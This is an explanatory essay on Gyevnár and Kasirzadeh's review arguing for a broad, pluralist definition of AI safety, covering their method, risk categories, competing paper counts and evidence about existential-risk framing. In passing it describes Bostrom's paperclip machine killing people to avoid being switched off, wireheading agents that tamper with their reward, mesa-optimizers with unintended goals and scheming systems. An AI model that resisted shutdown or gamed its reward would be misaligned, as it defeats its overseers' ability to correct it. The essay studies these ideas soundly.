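# "AI Safety for Everyone": Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's Case for a Broad, Pluralist AI Safety Field

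## What do Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue about the meaning of "AI safety"?

"AI Safety for Everyone" is a review of AI safety research by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Gyevnár is a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI systems that can explain their behaviour. Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher who teaches at Carnegie Mellon and also works at Google DeepMind. They posted a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in April.

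Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety should not be defined by existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They think the field should make room for many dangers, methods and motives. They base this on a systematic review of 383 papers, which is a literature survey that follows a stated procedure for finding, choosing and sorting papers so that others can repeat it. They found that most published work on AI safety deals with practical faults in present AI systems, and very little deals with the end of humanity.

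### Two uses of one term

People use "AI safety" in a wide sense and a narrow one. The wide sense covers any effort to prevent harm from AI, such as a car's vision system missing a pedestrian in fog or a hiring program marking down women. The narrow sense covers only work on preventing catastrophe, above all existential risk from future systems much more capable than today's.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name the two senses in *What Is AI Safety?*. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the wide definition if asked, yet speak and act as if the narrow one were true. Their examples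 include the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which opens with accidents and misuse in general and then singles out existential risk as the field's particular concern.

The narrow sense of "AI safety" has a history in the community that works on existential risk from AI. In the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a long-time member of that community quotes their own 2021 doctoral thesis, which described "AI safety" as having been, until recently, the usual name for technical work on reducing that risk.

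This usage rests on an argument that Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its first premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have humane goals. Its second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom's well-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without malice, it might kill people to prevent them from turning it off or to use the atoms in their bodies. For someone persuaded by this argument, making AI safe means first of all preventing that outcome.

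Both senses appear in American policy. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor later vetoed. Under the Blueprint, safety meant keeping the risks of a system in normal use, including discrimination, below an acceptable level. SB 1047 was aimed chiefly at incidents with mass casualties or very large financial damage. A developer could satisfy either text while failing to meet the other. According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, an article on international cooperation, no standards body or international organisation has established a shared formal definition of AI safety.

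### How existential risk came to the front in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement concerned only extinction, though in the press release the center also called it crucial to address the harms that AI already causes.

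Governments took up the subject within months. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public risk assessment, recounts that the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The editors of *Nature* objected, urging people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. Around the time of the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute for the United Kingdom, and the United States set up its own. *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, written for Tech Policy Press that month, uses "AI safety" more as the name of a well-funded community, the "existential risk" camp, than as the name of a concept.

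In July, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) had raised a different objection in *Science*. It noted that companies and governments were turning to AI safety for answers about advanced AI. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models. The big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the field's prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for the critical questions and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers.

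"Sociotechnical" here means treating an AI system together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects. After a workshop covered by Stanford Ethics in Society, Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, said that goals such as safety require both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. Lazar and Nelson's complaint is therefore about method as much as subject matter. They applied it to the potential dangers of advanced AI as well as to current ones, so it also applies to researchers who care only about extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite their piece and list the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" among the questions that need more research.

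### What turns on the definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give reasons to think that a dispute over the name of a field has practical consequences. A discipline's boundaries shape what its members read and whom they collaborate with. They also affect whom outsiders treat as experts, and so whom officials listen to when they write policy. Money and public attention are scarce, and a project outside the boundaries has a weaker claim to either.

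On 14 February 2025, for example, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

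Ministers presented this as continuity. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in the department would deal with bias, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge that funds remedies for discrimination. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, expressed deep concern in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

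The government kept fraud and abuse images, which are present harms, in the institute's remit, so it did not separate existential risk from everything else. Kyle also kept a place for future dangers, including the possibility that risks might come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. The government left out bias, a central topic of AI ethics, which is the usual name for research on injustice, accountability and other social harms of AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the conferences FAccT and AIES as the two main venues for this research. On the wide definition of AI safety, an institute with "safety" in its name would have had reason to study bias, but an institute for security could leave it to others.

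### The argument, step by step

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's case for the wide definition runs as follows.

1. Public discussion and research increasingly tie AI safety to existential risk from advanced AI, to the point of suggesting that work on AI safety must involve taking existential threats seriously.
2. This framing has three drawbacks. It may exclude researchers and practitioners who are committed to safe AI but approach it from another angle. It could mislead the public into thinking that AI safety concerns existential scenarios alone. And it may breed resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of existential risk.
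3. Published research on AI safety is in fact broad. It addresses many concrete problems of current systems and continues the work of older safety fields.
4. The field therefore needs an "epistemically inclusive and pluralistic" conception of AI safety, one that accommodates the whole range of concerns, motivations and perspectives already present in it.

The drawbacks in step 2 each concern a different group. If "AI safety" means preventing extinction, an engineer who tests whether a medical image classifier still gives correct answers on blurred scans has no obvious place in the field, however many patients the work protects. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a short restatement of the paper for policy readers, makes this point about the safety engineers who already repair brittle systems. The public may come to believe that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.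 The worry about resistance concerns legislators. A practical lawmaker who hears a safety rule defended with talk of superintelligence may reject it as science fiction, even if the rule would also have prevented ordinary failures.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare AI safety to system safety, the engineering tradition of preventing accidents in complex technology such as aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. Engineers in this tradition identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and then change the design or its operation to reduce the total risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the same habits in AI research. Researchers who train a software agent in simulation before letting it act in the world do roughly what airlines do with flight simulators. Researchers who defend a model against manipulated inputs practice a version of cybersecurity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore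 want people to see AI safety as a new part of technological safety. Kasirzadeh writes that treating AI as an outlier from this lineage is "ahistorical".

The word "epistemically" in step 4 refers to knowledge and evidence. Epistemic pluralism is the view that a field should accept several methods, motivations and kinds of evidence rather than privilege one set. Under this view, both a mathematical proof about a hypothetical rational agent and a crash test of a warehouse robot would count as AI safety research, and neither researcher would have to share the other's reasons for doing the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect that including more people could bring more funding, support and practical solutions. They also expect that newcomers might take a new look at existential risk and help demystify it.

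Kasirzadeh argues that this would let lawmakers write rules against specific, observable failures without deciding whether superintelligence is coming. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that a self-driving car should obey the speed limit. Kasirzadeh would require developers to test AI systems against manipulated inputs wherever lives or rights are at stake, and would set up a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. Interdisciplinary bodies based on drug-safety committees would audit AI models and try to replicate claims about them.

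Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that fixes for present systems will not scale to a superintelligent one. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced incrementally. Early aircraft inspections grew over decades into today's strict airworthiness rules, and she says AI standards could develop in the same way, although she grants that AI presents fundamentally different challenges. The second objection is that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding. She agrees that focus has value but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She adds that visible short-term safety gains can help sustain long-term investment in reducing existential risk.

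### What the authors do not claim

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe existential risk as a significant area of research and policy debate, and write that their findings do not remove the need to investigate it. In her restatement, Kasirzadeh objects more narrowly to treating extinction by superintelligent AI as the only or most urgent ground for AI policy. She thinks a credible agenda continues to consider unlikely catastrophes while giving priority to risks that people can already measure and reduce.

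In her own work on existential risk, Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently cripples its potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken institutions, markets and social trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Her examples of these disruptions include disinformation, mass surveillance and discrimination, all familiar subjects of AI ethics. She argues that the accumulative view can reconcile positions on AI risk that seem incompatible.

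## How was the review done, and what did it find?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked which types of risk AI safety research addresses across the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning. They also asked what remedies recent research proposes, whether algorithms, design principles or recommendations for governance. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, had already surveyed the field quantitatively and identified value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, as its most important long-term topic.

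### From 2,783 candidates to 383 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases that index academic work from many disciplines. To come up in the search, a paper needed all of the following in its title, abstract or author keywords:

1. a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence", "AGI" or "reinforcement learning";
2. a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
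3. a word associated with some stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "model" for development, "train" or "data" for deployment, "online" for operation, or a word beginning with "delet" for decommissioning.

The life-cycle words can't have excluded many papers, since most machine-learning abstracts contain at least one of "model", "data" and "system". The search selected papers mainly by the words for safety, robustness and alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ended the search on 1 November 2023.

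These databases miss much work that researchers post online without peer review. To catch some of it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used snowball sampling, finding more papers by following the citations of 11 that they considered highly influential. One of the 11 was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known research agenda from 2016. Another proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other, and a third surveyed machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.

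After removing duplicates, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from snowballing. They screened titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full. They excluded a paper if it did not focus on AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or if its results applied only to one narrow field. When they reused these criteria in 2026, they gave safe AI for electrical grids as an example of work that was too specific.

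The screening left 383 papers, about 14% of the candidates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not say how many of these came from snowballing. If all 117 papers found that way passed the screening, they would make up almost a third of the sample.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added their own keywords to those the papers' authors had supplied, and refined the list as they read. They then used the keywords to group the papers by method and by the risks each paper addressed.

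### The eight types of risk

The grouping produced eight risk types, which build on an earlier scheme from DeepMind. The counts below are from the preprint, and the percentages are shares of the 383 papers.

| Risk type | Papers | Share of papers | Example of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | 28.7% | Measuring how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 18.8% | Checking whether the heat maps that supposedly explain a network's decision really depend on the network |
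| System misspecification | 66 | 17.2% | Deleting the influence of some training data without retraining the whole model |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | 14.9% | Using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | 14.1% | Testing whether a software agent can learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | 12.8% | Studying small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network misclassify it |
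| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | 12.3% | Training a network to keep working on data from a different source |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 5.2% | Designing an agent that does not resist correction by its operators |

These percentages differ from those in the preprint, which gives 23.2% for noise and outliers. The preprint's caption describes its percentages as shares of the selected papers, but the eight counts add up to 475 because one paper can address several types of risk. Dividing 110 by 475 gives 23.2%, so that figure is a share of risk labels. Dividing 110 by the 383 papers gives 28.7%. The order of the categories is the same either way.

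The chart of publications by year has a similar problem. Its bars for 2015 to 2023 add up to 441, more than the number of papers reviewed, so they probably also represent labels. The missing 34 labels would then belong to papers from before 2015, and the review does cite work from as early as 1998. If so, the yearly number of labels rose from 10 in 2017 to 117 in the first ten months of 2023.

### Methods and vocabulary

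Each of the 383 papers has only one method category. The largest group, with 115 papers (30.0%), develops and tests algorithms for making machine learning safer, such as classifiers that tolerate noisy data. Another 86 papers (22.5%) train simulated agents, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Analysis frameworks, which include benchmarks and datasets, account for 48 papers.

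The remaining categories are smaller:

- theoretical algorithms, usually with mathematical proofs (34);
- theoretical frameworks (24);
- design frameworks (21);
- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network (21);
- philosophy (15);
- literature reviews (12);
- real-world testing, for example of robots that work alongside people (7).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh remark on how little real-world testing they found. They also call literature reviews "a substantial portion" of the research, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 12 out of 383 papers.

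In her later article for policy readers, Kasirzadeh wrote that roughly two-thirds of the papers "propose or empirically test concrete mitigation techniques". She did not say how she reached that figure. One possible source is a chart in the preprint that separates theoretical from applied work:

| | No algorithm | With algorithm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical or not evaluated | 49 | 15 | 64 |
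| Applied and evaluated | 25 | 102 | 127 |
| Total | 74 | 117 | 191 |

The 127 applied papers are 66.5% of the chart's total but only 33.2% of the 383 papers in the review. The chart's total is therefore about 191, so at least 192 papers must be missing from it. The caption notes that some papers appear in more than one group, but this cannot explain the gap because counting papers more than once would raise the total.

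The method categories support her claim better. Applied algorithms, simulated agents, theoretical algorithms and real-world testing account for 242 papers, or 63% of the whole sample. "Roughly two-thirds" is therefore fair if it includes techniques that researchers have proposed but not tested. If the chart's 127 papers are the only ones with adequate tests, the figure would be wrong for tested techniques.

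Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mapped the vocabulary of the papers. They used software that links terms when they occur in the same title or abstract, and found four clusters:

- **People and society:** terms such as trust, accountability and safety assurance. This was the largest cluster.
- **Safe reinforcement learning:** the control of agents under constraints in uncertain surroundings.
- **Supervised learning:** mostly classification, with an emphasis on accuracy and tolerance of noise.
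- **Adversarial attacks:** ways to fool neural networks and ways to defend them.

A cluster's size depends on terms rather than papers. The large first cluster shows that many abstracts use the language of human welfare, but they may do so only to explain why a technical problem matters, so we can't conclude that most papers study people.

### Why the table cannot give a share for existential risk

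The 20 papers on undesirable behaviour include the work that sounds most like existential-risk research, but the category is broader than that. Some of the papers directly discuss how a malevolent or superintelligent AI might arise and how people might contain it. Others concern corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. The category also includes abstract proofs about rational agents, which a researcher can study without holding any view on human extinction.

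Work closely tied to existential risk also appears elsewhere in the table. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh discuss mesa-optimization, in which one optimizer creates another, under "lack of control enforcement". The fear is that a trained model might pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. They put wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, under both that heading and "undesirable behaviour", citing the same paper each time. Interpretability research falls under "lack of monitoring", though some interpretability researchers hope to detect dangerous intentions in future systems.

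The categories describe how a system can fail, but not how much damage the failure would do or why researchers chose to study it. The 5.2% figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for existential-risk research. Kasirzadeh wrote that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. That may well be true, but she gave no number, and readers cannot calculate one from the published categories.

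### What the sample favours and what it misses

The search for words beginning with "robust" brought in a good deal of ordinary machine learning. In statistics and computer science, a robust method is often just one that copes with bad data. Under noise and outliers, for example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a paper on recognising names in text when some of the training labels are wrong. Such a method could make a medical or legal system safer, but a researcher could also work on it only to get better results. The requirement that a paper be motivated by safe AI should have removed papers with only that second aim, though applying it takes judgement. Excluding all 110 papers on noise and outliers would still leave 273, spread over the other seven risk types.

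The rule against narrow applications has the opposite effect. It probably removed many papers by engineers with no interest in existential risk, because much traditional safety engineering deals with one kind of machine or one industry. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list neither this rule nor the choice of search terms among the review's limitations.

Their search terms also leave out bias, fairness and discrimination, so the database search could find a paper on a racist hiring algorithm only if it used a word such as "safe" or "robust". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give an idea of how much such a search can miss. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers they kept, 2,959 (46%) matched only ethics keywords,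 so a search for the safety keywords alone would have missed them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention bias among the risks in their closing discussion, but none of their eight risk types is devoted to it. Given how they searched, we can't infer much from that absence about how much researchers care about bias.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more open about the effect of relying on peer review. They acknowledge that it excludes a significant part of AI safety research, that new work often appears first as a preprint, and that snowballing only partly makes up for this. They also left out the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they describe as central to discussion in certain communities. These communities include many of the people most worried about existential risk, so the omission probably lowers the share of work on existential risk in the sample. For their 2026 comparison of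 AI safety and AI ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers, mainly from laboratories and research groups, but still excluded blog posts.

The date of the search matters too, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that their findings may not reflect the latest advances. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) shows how fast the literature has changed since. Silva and Oduro had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, using the titles and abstracts. It identified 160 AI safety papers from 2023, 580 from 2024 and 1,282 from 2025. About 85% of the safety papers in their collection date from after the year Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped searching. The 383 papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review therefore describe the field before most of the research on current models was done.

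Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list the judgement involved in adding keywords as a limitation because it introduces some bias. They believe the effect is minimal because they reviewed so many papers, but reviewing more papers does not correct a consistent error, such as misclassifying a certain kind of paper. A common check is to have two people classify the same papers independently and report how often they agree, but the preprint does not include this figure.

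### How other definitions change the total

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counted far more articles. According to its *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide.

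ETO had staff label articles by hand, used the results to build a classifier, and ran it on a large collection of English-language AI articles. ETO made its definition deliberately broad and asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates. The definition covers robustness, noisy data and explainability. It also covers undesired bias, which the review's search terms do not. It usually excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the review's 11 starting papers, would probably not count.

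Silva and Oduro define AI safety much more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classify robustness research on narrow or already deployed models separately, which would remove much of the review's largest category.

| Count | AI safety papers | Source of the papers | What the definition includes |
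|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 383 | Two databases up to November 2023, plus snowballing | Work motivated by safe AI, including robustness |
| ETO | About 45,000 | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Robustness, explainability, bias and alignment |
| Roytburg and Miller | 3,483 | 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Papers with at least one safety keyword, including 609 that also match ethics keywords |
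| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems |

The totals are not directly comparable because they cover different years and publications, but different definitions also explain some of the variation. When Silva and Oduro compared their results with Roytburg and Miller's, the two teams agreed closely on which papers belonged to AI ethics. They differed on AI safety because Roytburg and Miller had included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro conclude that the scope of safety is "a definitional choice".

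Even with their narrow definition, Silva and Oduro found little work on the most dramatic dangers. Interpretability alone accounted for 761 of the 2,182 papers. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems, or methods for controlling systems that may be untrustworthy. Their count, which extends to 2025, agrees with Kasirzadeh's impression that few published papers deal explicitly with extinction. But like the review, it leaves out preprints and forums, and some interpretability papers may have been motivated by a fear of catastrophe that their abstracts don't mention.

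ETO's total also raises a question about the review's search. Taken literally, the search terms would match almost any machine-learning paper that calls its model robust, so they should have returned many thousands of results, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report 2,666. They probably applied another limit that the preprint does not describe, and anyone repeating the review would need to know it.

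## Do the findings justify a broader definition of AI safety?

The review shows that researchers who say they want safe AI mostly work on faults in present systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that the field needs an inclusive definition. That conclusion needs another premise, because counting papers shows only how researchers use a term. Many cancer research papers report work on cells or mice, but that doesn't make the field the study of cells and mice. Similarly, someone could hold that AI safety exists to prevent catastrophe, even if most of its papers solve smaller problems that contribute to that goal.

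The count also depends on a definition chosen beforehand. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used search terms and a test of motive that admitted work on noisy data, and a defender of the narrow definition can reply that such work was never AI safety. Silva and Oduro object to the narrow definition but chose it because it determines which risks AI companies must act on under their own safety frameworks. They then used their counts to criticise it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review does establish that many researchers already work as if the broad definition were true, but it doesn't settle whether others should adopt it.

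Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer a way to decide using conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which concept it would be best to have, regardless of what people now mean by the word. They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. The review's findings are relevant to the first aim. On the second, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only that the existential-risk framing may exclude researchers, mislead the public and provoke resistance to safety measures. The review tested none of these possibilities.

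### Evidence on excluded researchers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support the claim about exclusion with magazine and newspaper articles, a statement from technology professionals and a scholarly comment. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why the field does so little research with human participants.

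Respondents rated obstacles from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did and saw less advantage in studying people than sociotechnical researchers did. One interviewee said of a conference meant for both communities that "the safety groups have money and presence". A doctoral student described slipping sociotechnical work into a thesis for an adviser who cared about benchmarks and artificial general intelligence.

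These are real barriers, but they concern methods and money. Bo and colleagues also asked about four risks, including human extinction, and respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each was. That is evidence against the idea that belief in existential risk divides them. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so they would have missed anyone the framing had driven out of the field. They also did not ask about the framing directly. *Abstracted Away* (2026) contains first-person accounts of alienation, but from computational AI research in general.

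### Evidence on a misled public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a claim close to the second drawback. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

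The headlines about existential risk worked as one would expect on their own subject. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes relative to the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
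|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase in Study 1 is statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The only decrease, in Study 2, was just short of significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The p-value in Study 3 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.4 is unlikely. Respondents also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

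The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about deepfakes. But they do not show what people think "AI safety" means, which is what concerns Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Someone may care about biased hiring software and still assume that an AI safety institute studies only rogue superintelligence.

They also do not cover distraction among officials and funders, a gap that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch believes such distraction occurred in Brussels. Its *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. But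 the order of events does not establish that the warning influenced her policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds similarly to the charge that talk of extinction feeds investment in AI, noting that the release of ChatGPT could explain both.

### Evidence on resistance to safety measures

Doubting existential risk does not always make AI experts hostile to safety work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so at least 26% agreed with the first statement but not the second. Respondents from industry were the most sceptical about catastrophe and the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, though there were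 fewer than 20 of them. The question did not define "safety work", so some respondents may have had ordinary engineering in mind.

Extinction is a poor message for recruiting the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most. The researchers want to build support for reducing existential risk, so they had little reason to hope for this result. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports a similar finding from the Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026.

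A message that fails to recruit people does not necessarily turn them against safety rules, which is what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh fear. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An off switch guards against loss of control, the danger at the centre of most extinction scenarios. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), focus groups of liberals and conservatives responded well to a case for safeguards that began with current problems such as jobs and privacy and ended with future catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can still mention extinction if they do not open with it.

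In autumn 2026, warnings of extinction drew wide public attention in the United States, and members of Congress proposed several bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None had become law by early December. The bills show that prominent talk of extinction does not stop legislators from proposing safety measures. They do not show that the warnings led to the bills, or that the same proposals would have won fewer supporters with a different justification. The drawback also concerns sceptics more than sponsors, and a bill may need sceptics' votes to pass. A better test would offer sceptical legislators the same rule with two different justifications and compare their support.

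The drawbacks of a narrow definition are plausible, but this evidence gives the broader definition only modest support. Poor recruitment is the best documented drawback, and campaigners could solve it by choosing better messages, without redefining the field.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a definition by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition without relying on public opinion. They first argue that a concern with catastrophe does not explain what the field's typical projects have in common. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods for making models robust or interpretable apply to both small and large dangers. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in their training text, and a definition that separates the two cases hides this common cause.

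Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first funds projects and consults experts based on how much they can reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm because the others rule out useful projects before judging them.

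They also argue that the catastrophic definition can lead to gatekeeping. If two teams run the same experiment on a current model and only one presents it as preparation for superintelligence, only that team has clearly done safety research under this definition, though both made the same contribution. Companies could also say they care about safety, meaning distant catastrophe, while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

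Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison of communities is weaker than it looks, because they stipulate that the first community chooses projects by how well they reduce harm. That assumption almost guarantees that it does best. It is unclear whether adopting the wider definition would make real funders choose this way. They might instead favour harms that are easy to count or that have effective lobbyists campaigning against them. A narrower focus can also have benefits. For example, public health may be better off because pandemic specialists do not study all disease.

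Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that AI safety includes work on both present harms and extinction. They go further by arguing that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that research on both kinds of harm should appear at the same conferences. But their definition does not cover all of AI ethics. Research on whether an algorithm has legitimate authority over people, or on justice for those it has already harmed, may have aims other than preventing harm.

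The two pairs disagree about the role of engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want people to see AI safety as an integral part of technological safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that AI researchers can learn from safety engineers, but they reject engineering methods as a test of what counts as AI safety. Such a test would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license large models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not propose that test, and they included philosophy papers in their sample. Their pluralism is still hard to reconcile with the engineering comparison, because something other than engineering has to unify a field that welcomes every method.

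### Does AI safety continue system safety?

Besides the parallels with flight simulators and cybersecurity, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare the language of trust and human welfare in the papers they sampled to aviation's concern for passengers and medicine's concern for patients. They link safe reinforcement learning to control theory, which engineers use to keep machines stable, and they link research on noisy data to reliability engineering. Kasirzadeh adds that every mature safety field follows three principles: redundancy, continuous monitoring, and updating the rules as evidence accumulates.

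These similarities are mostly in subject matter. Safety engineers find and reduce risks, but according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they also set an acceptable level of risk, defend the result in a written argument and repeat the process throughout a system's life. Researchers can make a classifier more tolerant of noise without taking any of these further steps.

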